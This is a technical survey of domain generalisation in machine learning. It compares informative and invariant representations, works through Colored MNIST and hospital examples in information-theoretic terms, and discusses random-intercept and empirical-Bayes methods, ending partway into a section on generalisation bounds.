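# Informative and invariant representations: when they help a model generalise to new environments

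## Environments, representations and the two properties

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from some sources so that it also predicts well on data from a source that differs from them. Researchers usually call it domain generalisation when the training data come from several distinct sources. For example, a team might train a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from a few hospitals, and another hospital with its own scanners and patients might then start to use it. The model often makes more errors at the new hospital. One family of remedies concerns the features that the model computes from its input and uses to make predictions. These features should carry a lot of information about the label within each training source, and something about them should stay the same across sources. Researchers agree less about what should stay the same than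 their terminology suggests.

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Arjovsky, 2019), uses the example of a translation system to distinguish generalising to new environments from ordinary generalisation. If engineers train the system on some United Nations documents and test it on others, the training and test data come from the same process, and standard statistical theory applies. The theory no longer applies when users type in their own colloquial sentences. Arjovsky adds that this harder problem can't be solved without assumptions, because test data unrelated to the training data can defeat any method. Every method must therefore assume something about what a new source shares with the old ones.

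### Training data from several environments

An environment is one source of data with its own distribution of inputs and labels, such as a hospital, a camera or a country. Many papers say "domain", and Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use "domain", "environment" and "group" interchangeably. Each training example has an input $X$, a label $Y$ and a record $E$ of the environment it came from. The learner sees nothing from the test environment before the model is finished. (In the neighbouring problem of domain adaptation, the learner does get unlabelled inputs from the target.)

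People often discard the record $E$. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, as an example. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. The shuffling also destroyed the evidence of which regularities held for every writer.

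A model has two parts. The representation $Z = f(X)$ is the set of features that it computes from the input, and the readout, often a linear classifier, turns $Z$ into a prediction. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the examples from all training environments, ignores $E$, and picks the representation $f$ and the readout $w$ that together minimise the average loss $\ell$:

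$$\min_{f,\,w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w(f(X)),\,Y)\big].$$

This formula favours features only according to how well they predict on the pooled data. Arjovsky and colleagues use photographs of cows and camels to show why this is a problem. Suppose that 80% of the cows stand in green pasture in one environment and 90% in another. Greenness predicts "cow" well in both, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying landscapes, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Greenness is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training environments but may not do so in a new one. The animal's shape is a stable feature, meaning that its relation to the label is the same in all environments of interest.

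*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) describes a model that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance differed significantly between clinics, and the possible causes included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of dilating eye drops. Each of these can become associated with the disease without causing it, for instance if staff more often leave the light on for patients who see badly.

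### The coloured-digit task

Arjovsky and colleagues also built an artificial task, Colored MNIST, in which the experimenter knows beforehand which feature is stable and which is a shortcut. Many later papers reuse or modify it. The construction takes a grey MNIST digit and proceeds as follows:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. The digit's shape now agrees with the label 75% of the time, in every environment.
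3. Choose a colour by copying the final label and flipping the copy with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments, and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Paint the digit red if the result is 1 and green if it is 0.

Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) points out that the finished image contains exactly the same information as the figure and colour together, so these are the only two cues a model can use.

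When shape and colour disagree in the training data, colour is right more often. The best rule for the pooled data is therefore to follow colour and ignore shape, which gives 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues' ERM network came close to this, with 87.4% in training (slightly above 85%, presumably because it had also memorised some images) and 17.1% in the test environment, far below the 50% of random guessing. An ERM network that saw only grey images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test environment, near the 75% that shape allows. So a network could learn the stable feature, shape, but ordinary training on coloured images favoured colour because it gave higher training accuracy.

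### Average and worst-case error

Whether colour is the wrong choice depends on whether the goal is low average risk or low worst-case risk. Let $R^e$ be a model's expected error, or risk, in environment $e$. Average risk is the mean of $R^e$ over environments drawn from some population, while worst-case risk is the largest $R^e$ in a set of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues aim for low worst-case risk over all environments that could plausibly arise. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, focus on the average. They measure how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the best ones available when the environment is also known.

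The two targets, average and worst-case error, can rank the same models in opposite order. In the coloured-digit task, a classifier that follows colour errs 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment, while one that follows shape errs 25% of the time in all three. If one new environment in ten resembles the test environment and the rest split evenly between the two training ones, colour has an average error of 22.5%, which is lower than shape's, but its worst-case error is still 90%. Shape has the lower average error only when more than about 13% of new environments resemble the test environment. Someone who deploys a model to hundreds of clinics may reasonably want different features from someone who must guarantee a minimum standard at each clinic.

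### Entropy, mutual information and informativeness

Information theory gives a way to measure both properties in bits. The entropy of a label, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, measures how uncertain the label is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0 bits. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, once $Z$ is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two, $I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid Z)$, and it is zero exactly when $Y$ and $Z$ are independent.

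Within-environment informativeness is the same quantity for somebody who already knows the environment:

$$I(Y;Z\mid E) = H(Y\mid E) - H(Y\mid Z,E).$$

Conditioning on $E$ matters. If one hospital treats mostly severe cases and another mostly healthy people, a feature that identifies the scanner predicts the diagnosis quite well over the pooled data, but it does not help predict the diagnosis within any single hospital.

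In the coloured-digit task, with the two labels equally common, shape carries 0.19 bits about the label in every environment. Colour carries 0.53 and 0.28 bits in the two training environments, about 0.40 on average, and 0.53 bits in the test environment. Someone who knew that the relation between colour and label had reversed in the test environment could swap the two colours and predict the label correctly 90% of the time. Measuring informativeness alone therefore does not reveal that the rule linking colour to label fails in the test environment.

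### Three conditions under one name

The idea that something should stay fixed across environments has origins in both causal inference and domain adaptation. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) started from the fact that a target variable, given all its direct causes, keeps the same distribution when experimenters interfere with anything except the target. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) worked on domain adaptation and trained features from which a second classifier could not identify the environment. Invariant risk minimisation (Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019) extended the causal idea from measured variables to features that a network learns from pixels.

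These lines of work share the word "invariant" and mean different things by it. For Ganin and colleagues, features are invariant if they have the same or very similar distributions in both environments. Arjovsky and colleagues ask that one readout be the best possible in every environment at once, which for the usual losses means that the expected label given the features is the same everywhere. (With a yes-or-no label, the expected label fixes the whole distribution.) Wang and Veitch call nearly the same condition "sufficiency invariance" and list it among five approaches, two of which match the distribution of the features, either overall or within each label class. Three conditions need separate names:

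| Condition | Statement | What is the same in every environment | Digit shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal invariance | $I(Z;E)=0$ | the distribution of the features | holds | holds |
| Class-conditional invariance | $I(Z;E\mid Y)=0$ | the distribution of the features within each label class | holds | fails |
| Predictive invariance | $I(Y;E\mid Z)=0$ | the distribution of the label, given the features | holds | fails |

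Colour passes the marginal test because half the images are red in every environment, so a method that only matches feature distributions cannot rule it out. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) requires at least one input column to carry 0.05 nats (0.07 bits) of information about the environment. Its reason is that an invariance penalty otherwise has nothing to act on, which seems sensible. But in Colored MNIST, neither shape nor colour alone carries any information about which training environment an image came from, and together they carry only about 0.002 bits. The dataset would therefore fail the check, even though its environments differ in how strongly colour predicts the label, which is the difference that matters here.

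Class-conditional invariance can hold without predictive invariance, and vice versa. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at every hospital, so class-conditional invariance holds. At a hospital where half the patients are sick, a patient with the symptom has the disease with probability 0.89. At one where a tenth are sick, the probability is 0.47. Predictive invariance therefore fails, and a readout that calls every patient with the symptom sick is usually right about them at the first hospital but wrong slightly more often than right at the second. The reverse can happen with age. If the chance of disease at each age is the same at every hospital but one hospital serves older people, predictive invariance holds, but class-conditional invariance fails because the sick patients at that hospital are older.

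The right condition for a problem depends on what causes what. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) pairs each condition with a causal structure. Class-conditional invariance fits problems where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Predictive invariance fits problems where the features cause the label. Marginal invariance fits problems where a hidden factor influences both the label and the parts of the input that should not matter. Wang and Veitch give product reviews as an example of this third case. Cheerful readers rate more reviews as helpful, cheerful writers write differently, and the link between the two differs between books and electronics. Behnam and Wang warn that a method that enforces the wrong condition can remove the very information that predicts the label.

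Sometimes no useful representation satisfies the condition. Slavutsky and Blei observe that if hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, the environment affects the label directly, and in general no function of the X-ray makes the label independent of the hospital.

### Why neither property is enough alone

A constant representation, which assigns the same value to every input, has the same distribution in every environment and within every class. It is also predictively invariant if the label distribution is the same in every environment, because $I(Y;E\mid Z) = I(Y;E) = 0$. Such a representation is useless for prediction, but training can still produce one. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a public attempt to reproduce the coloured-digit experiments in code, reports that its most common failure came from weighting the invariance penalty too heavily, which collapsed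 the features to a single value for all images and left accuracy stuck at 50% in every environment.

At the opposite extreme, a representation can be the raw input, $Z = X$. No function of $X$ carries more information about the label, so this representation is as informative as possible within each environment, but every shortcut also remains available to the readout. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, analyse a model with two binary features, one that always equals the label and one that disagrees with it at a rate set by the environment. A classifier that relies on the second feature has an error equal to that rate in every environment. Even if every possible input occurs in training, its error in a new environment can come arbitrarily close to 100%, because inputs that were rare in training can become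 common.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a network on Waterbirds, a set of bird images in which 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land). The network correctly classified 10.9% of waterbirds on land. Its training objective rewards compact, well-separated classes and differs from the usual classification loss, so this result does not measure how well ERM performs. But it shows that a representation trained to separate the classes can fail badly on images with misleading backgrounds.

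For the coloured digits, we can calculate both quantities for four candidate representations with simple arithmetic from how the digits were constructed. The information figures weight the two training environments equally, and the accuracies are for the readout that performs best on the pooled training data.

| Representation | Informativeness $I(Y;Z\mid E)$, bits | Violation of predictive invariance $I(Y;E\mid Z)$, bits | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
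|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Digit shape | 0.19 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 0.40 | 0.014 | 85% | 10% |
| Whole image | 0.50 | 0.012 | 85% | 10% |

Selecting shape requires both properties. Shape is the most informative candidate that does not violate predictive invariance, but the whole image is more informative and a constant is equally invariant. Colour is ruled out by only a thin margin, since in the training environments it violates predictive invariance by 0.014 bits and has an advantage of more than 0.2 bits in informativeness. The violation would be 0.42 bits if the test environment were added to the two training environments with equal weight, though the learner never sees that environment.

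## Information theory: how both properties lower average error

The comparison of shape and colour left open how much informativeness a model should give up to depend less on the environment. If we measure error by log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, and average it over environments, then reducing dependence on the environment by one bit makes up for losing exactly one bit of informativeness. This follows from an identity that Slavutsky and Blei derive.

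### The identity, step by step

Log loss charges a model $-\log_2 q$ bits, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A 90% forecast for the correct label costs 0.15 bits and a 10% forecast costs 3.3 bits. With the best possible readout, the average loss is $H(Y\mid Z)$ for a model that sees only the representation, and $H(Y\mid X)$ for one that sees the whole input. The difference is the extra log loss caused by compressing $X$ to $Z$:

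$$H(Y\mid Z) - H(Y\mid X) = I(Y;X\mid Z).$$

To see how the environment comes in, take everything that the input and the environment together could add for someone who already knows $Z$. That total is $I(Y;X,E\mid Z)$, and the chain rule of mutual information lets us count it in either order: what one variable adds, plus what the other adds after that. Counting the input first gives

$$I(Y;X,E\mid Z) = I(Y;X\mid Z) + I(Y;E\mid X).$$

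(Strictly, the last term is $I(Y;E\mid X,Z)$, but anyone who knows $X$ can compute $Z$, so $Z$ drops out.) Counting the environment first gives

$$I(Y;X,E\mid Z) = I(Y;E\mid Z) + I(Y;X\mid E,Z).$$

Both right-hand sides equal the same total, and therefore

$$I(Y;X\mid Z) = I(Y;E\mid Z) + I(Y;X\mid E,Z) - I(Y;E\mid X).$$

The term $I(Y;E\mid Z)$ is the environment dependence of the representation, and it is zero exactly when predictive invariance holds. The term $I(Y;X\mid E,Z)$ is the information about the label that is lost by compressing the input to $Z$ when the environment is known. The subtracted term, $I(Y;E\mid X)$, is the information the environment adds about the label beyond the full input, and it does not depend on the choice of features.

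Within-environment informativeness is hidden in the middle term, because $I(Y;X\mid E,Z) = I(Y;X\mid E) - I(Y;Z\mid E)$: what the compression loses is what the input had minus what the representation kept. Substituting this gives

$$I(Y;X\mid Z) = I(Y;E\mid Z) - I(Y;Z\mid E) + \big[I(Y;X\mid E) - I(Y;E\mid X)\big].$$

The bracket depends only on the data, so the extra loss falls by one bit if informativeness rises by one bit or environment dependence falls by one bit, with the other held fixed. In practice, though, almost any change to a representation changes both. If a network drops colour, for example, it loses both informativeness and environment dependence.

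Slavutsky and Blei's average risk compares a model with an ideal predictor that also knows the environment. They split it into three parts: $I(Y;E\mid X)$, the compression loss $I(Y;X\mid Z)$, and a mismatch between what the readout predicts and the true distribution of the label given $Z$. With the identity, the first two parts merge and the minus sign disappears:

$$\text{average risk} = I(Y;E\mid Z) + I(Y;X\mid E,Z) + \text{readout mismatch}.$$

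This is probably the most useful form, because every term is an error we want to be small. The sum can't go below $I(Y;E\mid X)$, however good the features are. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (Dong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) proves the same lower bound for every predictor that isn't given the environment.

All of these quantities are averages over a joint distribution of environments, inputs and labels. They describe the error at a new hospital only if that hospital comes from the same population as the hospitals in the calculation. Slavutsky and Blei assume this, and so do Dong and colleagues, who also analyse the gap that arises when a model fits the particular environments it was trained on. The sample size that matters here is mostly the number of environments, because a million X-rays from two hospitals are still only two draws from the population of hospitals.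 In *Neural Generalized Mixed-Effects Models* (Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei, 2026), an analysis of models for grouped data, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of groups, so halving it takes four times as many groups.

### The price of colour

Applying the chain rule to $I(Y;Z,E)$ in the same way gives an equivalent form that is easier to use on examples:

$$I(Y;Z) = I(Y;Z\mid E) - I(Y;E\mid Z) + I(Y;E).$$

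The left side is the information that the representation carries about the label in the pooled data, without environment labels. Ordinary training with log loss optimises for a large value of this quantity. In the coloured-digit task, both labels are equally common in every environment, so $I(Y;E)=0$ and pooled information equals informativeness minus environment dependence. The figures below illustrate this using the flip rates that generated the data, without a trained network. Small discrepancies in the last digit come from rounding.

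| Environments, equally weighted | Representation | Informativeness $I(Y;Z\mid E)$, bits | Environment dependence $I(Y;E\mid Z)$, bits | Pooled information $I(Y;Z)$, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two training | Colour | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.390 |
| Two training | Shape | 0.189 | 0 | 0.189 |
| Two training | Whole image | 0.501 | 0.012 | 0.489 |
| Training and test | Colour | 0.447 | 0.418 | 0.029 |
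| Training and test | Shape | 0.189 | 0 | 0.189 |
| Training and test | Whole image | 0.534 | 0.324 | 0.211 |

With only the two training environments, colour carries 0.2 bits more pooled information than shape, so ordinary pooled training favours it. Suppose we instead maximise $I(Y;Z\mid E) - \lambda\, I(Y;E\mid Z)$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of an invariance penalty. Pooled training corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. Colour's advantage in informativeness is 0.216 bits and its environment dependence is 0.0144 bits, so shape scores higher than colour only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 15. If the network can use both cues, $\lambda$ must exceed about 25 for shape to score higher than the whole image, because the whole image is more informative than colour and slightly less dependent on the environment.

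Adding the test environment at equal weight changes the picture without any penalty. Colour's pooled information collapses to 0.029 bits and shape wins easily. The whole image still has a small lead over shape, 0.211 bits to 0.189, but this no longer does any harm to accuracy. When the two cues disagree in the pooled data, shape is now right two times in three, so the best readout always follows shape and uses colour only to adjust its confidence. Its accuracy is 75% in every environment. (This is also a reminder that the identity concerns log loss: here two representations differ in log loss and have identical accuracy.)

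The penalty is meant to correct for training environments that understate colour's environment dependence, which is 29 times as large across all three environments as across the two used for training. A large $\lambda$ compensates for this, but the right value depends on unseen environments, so the learner can't determine it from the training data.

Where the training environments are numerous and representative, a separate penalty has little to add. Pooled log loss already charges for environment dependence at the correct price, and a higher price can only raise the average loss. The penalty matters when the environments are few or share a bias. Suppose that colour reverses in a fifth of all environments. Shape is then the better cue on average, since the break-even point is about 13% for log loss just as it was for accuracy. But two training environments picked at random will both miss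 the reversal 64% of the time. Ten will all miss it 11% of the time, and twenty about 1% of the time. (Anyone who needs a worst-case guarantee has a separate reason to pay more than the average price.)

If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both training environments, its environment dependence would be exactly zero, and the objective would select colour at every value of $\lambda$. A penalty can only amplify an existing difference between training environments.

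### When the environment changes the label

So far, the coloured digits have included a cue, shape, whose relation to the label never changes. Slavutsky and Blei are mainly interested in problems with no such cue. In their hospital example, diagnostic criteria differ between hospitals, so the same X-ray can receive opposite labels.

In a simplified version of the problem, an X-ray shows severity on a scale from 0 to 100, and patients at two equally large hospitals are spread evenly over this scale. Hospital A records pneumonia above 40 and hospital B above 60. A representation that keeps the severity score is as informative as possible, at 0.971 bits, because severity determines the label once the hospital is known. Its environment dependence is 0.2 bits, because a fifth of the patients lie between 40 and 60, where the label depends only on the hospital. A constant representation has zero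 informativeness, and its environment dependence is 0.029 bits, because hospital A records pneumonia in 60% of patients and hospital B in 40%.

Severity has the same distribution at both hospitals, so any feature computed from it does too. The environment dependence of such a feature is at least $I(Y;E)$, which is 0.029 bits, so no representation here can achieve predictive invariance. A method that only minimises environment dependence will choose the constant, which gives predictions that are right only half the time on average, whereas a model that keeps severity and cuts at 50 agrees with each hospital's own label for 90% of its patients.

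Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, name two conditions that predictive invariance needs to remove the effect of a shift. Some representation must satisfy it, and satisfying it on the training data must imply satisfying it overall. To break the first condition, they altered the coloured digits so that some labels became more frequent in some environments. No representation of these images makes the label independent of the environment. Class-conditional invariance was still possible, and it was the only one of the four criteria they compared that kept the readout accurate on the test data without discarding all the information in the image. So a direct effect of the environment on the label doesn't rule out every kind of invariance. Here only the label frequencies changed, not how the digits within each class looked. Differences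 in diagnostic criteria are harder to handle, because they also change which patients belong to each class.

To decide whether forcing predictive invariance is worthwhile, Slavutsky and Blei compare two representations. One, $Z_{\text{inv}}$, has the smallest environment dependence available, and the other, $Z_{\text{alt}}$, comes from a method that tolerates some dependence. By the identity, $Z_{\text{alt}}$ has the lower compression loss exactly when

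$$I(Y;X\mid E,Z_{\text{inv}}) - I(Y;X\mid E,Z_{\text{alt}}) \;>\; I(Y;E\mid Z_{\text{alt}}) - I(Y;E\mid Z_{\text{inv}}).$$

The left side is the predictive information lost by requiring invariance, and the right side is the resulting reduction in environment dependence. For the two hospitals, with the constant as $Z_{\text{inv}}$ and severity as $Z_{\text{alt}}$, the loss is 0.971 bits and the reduction is 0.171 bits, so forcing invariance hurts. For shape and colour across all three digit environments, the loss is 0.258 bits and the reduction is 0.418 bits, so forcing invariance helps. Slavutsky and Blei state the inequality for their own method, but the algebra works for any two representations. The inequality uses quantities averaged over the whole population of environments, so a few training environments can't establish whether it holds.

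The two aims can also be compatible. Slavutsky and Blei prove that if some invariant representation keeps everything in the input that helps to predict the label, then the most compressed of the representations with the lowest average risk is also invariant. This requires the input to reveal the stable features fully. An X-ray that shows the underlying disease only noisily may not meet this condition, and features that identify the hospital can then improve the prediction.

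### A random intercept for each environment

Slavutsky and Blei propose an alternative that comes from mixed-effects models, which researchers have used since the 1960s for data that come in groups, such as pupils within schools. Such a model has a part that all groups share and a part that differs from group to group. The simplest version gives each group its own intercept, a number added to all predictions for that group.

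With a neural network as the shared part, the model is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,\gamma_E] = \eta^{-1}\big(\beta^\top f(X) + \gamma_E\big), \qquad \gamma_E \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

For yes-or-no labels, $\eta^{-1}$ is usually the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The intercept $\gamma_E$ raises or lowers the odds of a positive label throughout environment $E$. In the two-hospital example, hospital A would have a positive intercept and hospital B a negative one. This is the same as moving the cut-off on a shared severity scale.

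For each hospital, training computes the joint probability of the labels at each possible value of the intercept $\gamma_E$, averages these probabilities over the normal distribution of intercepts, and adjusts $f$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ to make the result as large as possible across hospitals. All patients at one hospital share an intercept, so the intercept can account for a generally high rate of diagnosis there. This leaves the network to explain mostly the variation within hospitals, which is what within-environment informativeness measures.

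The average over intercepts has no closed form for yes-or-no labels, which had made it hard to combine with neural networks. Slavutsky and colleagues rewrite it as a one-dimensional differential equation, and the training procedure can differentiate the numerical solution. They must cut off the range of intercepts at some distance $M$, but the resulting error shrinks roughly like $e^{-M^2/2}$, so a modest range is enough.

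A new hospital has no labels from which to estimate an intercept, so the model averages over all the intercepts it might have:

$$q(y\mid x) = \int q(y\mid x,\gamma)\,\phi_\sigma(\gamma)\,d\gamma,$$

where $\phi_\sigma$ is the density of the normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With the logistic function, this never changes which of two labels is more probable. The predicted class depends only on whether the shared part $\beta^\top f(x)$ is positive. Averaging only makes the forecast more cautious. A shared part of 2 means a probability of 0.88 at a hospital with an intercept of zero, and about 0.78 at an unknown hospital if $\sigma = 2$. A large fitted $\sigma$ is itself informative, since it indicates that the environments differ in ways that the shared features don't explain.

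Slavutsky and Blei prove that minimising average risk is the same as maximising the expected log-likelihood of the label given the input. Ordinary training with log loss (ERM) already does this on pooled data, so with unlimited environments from the right population it would have the same target as the random-intercept model. Any advantage of random intercepts must therefore come from having a limited number of environments, where it helps to account for the fact that a thousand patients from one hospital are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence about hospitals in general.

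### How well random intercepts do in experiments

Slavutsky and Blei compared the random-intercept model with ERM and with methods that seek invariance. One of these was invariant risk minimisation, and another penalises differences in error between environments. For yes-or-no labels, they also included a method that encourages well-calibrated probabilities in every environment. The random-intercept model performed best in all four studies, but the studies are less decisive than that result suggests.

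Their simulation has a numerical environment variable $e$, a causal feature $c$ centred on $e$, and a second feature $s = \alpha e + \text{noise}$ that has no effect on the label. The label is $y = c + \alpha e + \text{noise}$, so $\alpha$ sets the strength of the environment's direct effect. They trained on 50 environments with 1,000 examples each, tested on 50 new ones, and repeated this ten times. The random-intercept model's risk nearly matched the theoretical optimum for every $\alpha$, while the other methods fell further behind as $\alpha$ grew, invariant risk minimisation most of all. In a harder version, the environment also changed the slope of $c$, which a random intercept can't represent. The random-intercept model still had the lowest risk, and came close to the optimum for $\alpha$ above 0.5.

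The formula for the optimum shows why a seemingly useless feature can help. If every variance is 1 and $\alpha = 1$, the lowest possible average risk is 0.21 bits. Without $s$ it rises to 0.29, because $s$ helps to reveal the environment. But the random-intercept model assumes that the input carries no information about the intercept, and in this simulation both features do. A model that fitted the shared rule within environments and applied this assumption exactly would predict $c$ and treat $\alpha e$ as noise, for a risk of 0.50 bits. It would approach the optimum only if the features revealed little about the environment. Slavutsky and Blei don't list the variances they used and show the risks only as curves, so it is hard to tell why their model did so well.

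In their version of the coloured digits, even digits have label 1 with probability 0.75 on average and odd digits with probability 0.25, and colour shifts these probabilities up or down by an amount $r$. The training environments have $r$ = 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The test environments have $r$ = 0.15, 0, −0.10, −0.15 and −0.20. The random-intercept model came closest to the best possible accuracy in every test environment and in a separate set-up where colour had no effect on the label. Slavutsky and Blei conclude that the model keeps useful information about colour without relying on it too much.

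Accuracy can't establish the first half of that conclusion, because a model that discarded colour altogether would have matched the highest achievable accuracy. Since $r$ never exceeds 0.20, the probability of label 1 is above one half for every even digit and below one half for every odd digit, whatever the colour. The most accurate rule therefore ignores colour in every environment, and it scores between 70% and 79%. The experiment does suggest that the random-intercept network was less misled by colour than the other models after a single pass through the data. It also tests conditions outside the theory, because reversed colours never occur in the population that supplied the training environments, and because the environment changes the effect of colour but not the overall rate of positive labels.

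Only the molecule experiment has printed results. The task is to predict whether a molecule is active in a laboratory test (an assay), and each environment is a group of molecules with the same core structure. Slavutsky and Blei selected four assays with at least 1,000 training examples and at least 5% active molecules. The last column of the table is an addition, explained below.

| Assay | ERM accuracy | Best invariance-seeking accuracy | Random-intercept accuracy | Lowest log loss among the other methods, nats | Random-intercept log loss, nats | Log loss of a constant forecast, nats |
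|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 588342 | 81.0% | 88.4% | 90.8% | 0.555 | 0.319 | 0.307 |
| 686979 | 79.0% | 73.2% | 82.8% | 1.187 | 0.508 | 0.459 |
| 504332 | 64.9% | 72.8% | 86.6% | 1.633 | 0.425 | 0.394 |
| 686978 | 65.4% | 72.7% | 77.1% | 1.490 | 0.619 | 0.538 |

The large margins are hard to interpret because Slavutsky and Blei give no result for a model that always predicts the more common class. On two of the assays, the random-intercept model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.000 across repetitions, which is what such a model would produce. The last column shows the log loss of a forecaster who ignores the molecule and always gives the common class a probability equal to its share of the data, assuming that this share equals the random-intercept model's accuracy. This forecaster would have had a lower log loss than the random-intercept model on all four assays. We can't confirm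 the assumption without the class shares, but the results are compatible with a model that learned almost nothing about individual molecules. The competing methods did even worse. On three assays, all of them had a log loss above 0.693, the log loss of answering 50% every time, so they were confidently wrong. Random intercepts probably prevented overconfidence here, but it is unclear whether they produced better features.

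The hospital experiment used Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue in which the model must detect tumours. Every method used the same small convolutional network, and the random-intercept model had the highest accuracy and the lowest log loss at hospitals it hadn't seen. Slavutsky and Blei present these results in a chart without values. They also point out that nobody knows whether these hospitals label images differently, so the result doesn't show that the model did better because the hospital directly affects the label.

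Slavutsky and colleagues had earlier tested the model on cell images from the RxRx1 dataset, grouped by imaging site. For new sites, it had higher accuracy and lower log loss than networks that received the site as an extra input. For sites in the training data, those networks were more accurate but had higher log loss. This fits the molecule results, where better predicted probabilities were also the clearest gain. None of the methods in that comparison was designed to achieve invariance.

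### What the input reveals about a new environment

The random-intercept model treats a new hospital as a random draw from the population, whatever its images look like. But the input often contains hints about which environment it came from. The correct average weights the forecast that would be right in each possible environment by how plausible that environment is given the input.

Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues (2026) build a method, EmBER, around these weights in *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes*. They assume that environments change only how common certain hidden states are, such as types of patient, and that each state always produces inputs and labels in the same way. The label rule given the input can still change, because the same ambiguous scan probably reflects different states at hospitals with different patients. EmBER learns to estimate which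 training environments a new input resembles and gives their predictions more weight in the average. In an example with two hidden states, they prove that this average approaches the right answer as the number of training environments grows, whereas an equally weighted average stays biased.

In a simulation built to fit these assumptions, EmBER reached 92.8% accuracy in new environments, close to the optimum of 93.4%, while all the other methods stayed below 59%. The gains on real data were smaller. EmBER distinguished quasars from stars with 92.1% accuracy in an unseen part of the sky, against 89.7% for ERM. When predicting sepsis at a held-out hospital unit, it ranked a patient who later developed sepsis above one who didn't 74.0% of the time, against 72.4% for invariant risk minimisation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. For colorectal cancer, predicted from gut bacteria,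 it had the lowest log loss of the five methods, 0.850 nats, but this was still worse than predicting 50% for everyone. The main comparisons don't include the random-intercept model, so they don't show which of the two ways of averaging works better. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar average in a recommender system, where the model infers a hidden environment from information about the user.

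A learner that may look at unlabelled inputs from the new environment can sometimes do more than average. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow the label rule to vary freely as long as some consequence of the label behaves the same everywhere. Imagine that patients with a certain X-ray receive on average 10 units of a drug if their doctors diagnose pneumonia and 2 units if they don't, and that this holds at all hospitals. At a new hospital we see the X-rays and the doses but not the diagnoses. If patients with this X-ray receive 6 units on average there, half of them must have the diagnosis. In general, if the averages are $g_1(x)$ with the diagnosis and $g_0(x)$ without it, then

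$$P(Y=1\mid x) = \frac{\text{average dose at the new hospital, given } x \;-\; g_0(x)}{g_1(x) - g_0(x)}.$$

The learner estimates $g_1$ and $g_0$ from labelled training data and the average dose from unlabelled data at the new hospital. The calculation fails if $g_1$ and $g_0$ are equal, and its accuracy depends on the link between diagnosis and dose staying stable. Goddard and Xiang report that their method beat the alternatives they tried, both on simulated data and on measurements from a physical light tunnel whose settings they could change. Because the method uses inputs from the new environment, it is domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation. Those inputs let it learn a new hospital's diagnostic criteria without seeing any diagnoses made there.

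## Generalisation bounds: when invariance seen in training carries over

The information identity describes average error over a population of environments. A worst-case guarantee needs a different assumption, about how much a feature that looks stable in training can change in other environments. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie et al., 2021) expresses this assumption as a function and uses it to bound the error in unseen environments.

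### Variation and informativeness of a single feature

A feature here is a single number $\phi(X)$, such as one coordinate of the representation. Let $P(\phi^e\mid y)$ be the feature's distribution among examples of class $y$ in environment $e$, and let $\rho$ be a distance between distributions. The usual choice is total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For a feature with only two values, total variation is the absolute difference in how often one of them occurs.

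The variation of a feature over a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ is the largest distance between any two environments within any one class:

$$\mathcal{V}(\phi,\mathcal{E}) = \max_{y}\,\sup_{e,e'\in\mathcal{E}} \rho\big(P(\phi^{e}\mid y),\,P(\phi^{e'}\mid y)\big).$$

It is zero exactly when the feature satisfies class-conditional invariance. Ye and colleagues also assume that all classes are equally common in every environment, and note that dropping this assumption would add a term to their bounds. The assumption excludes cases like the symptom that was a weaker sign of disease at the hospital where the disease was rarer. With equal class frequencies, a class-conditionally invariant representation is also predictively invariant.

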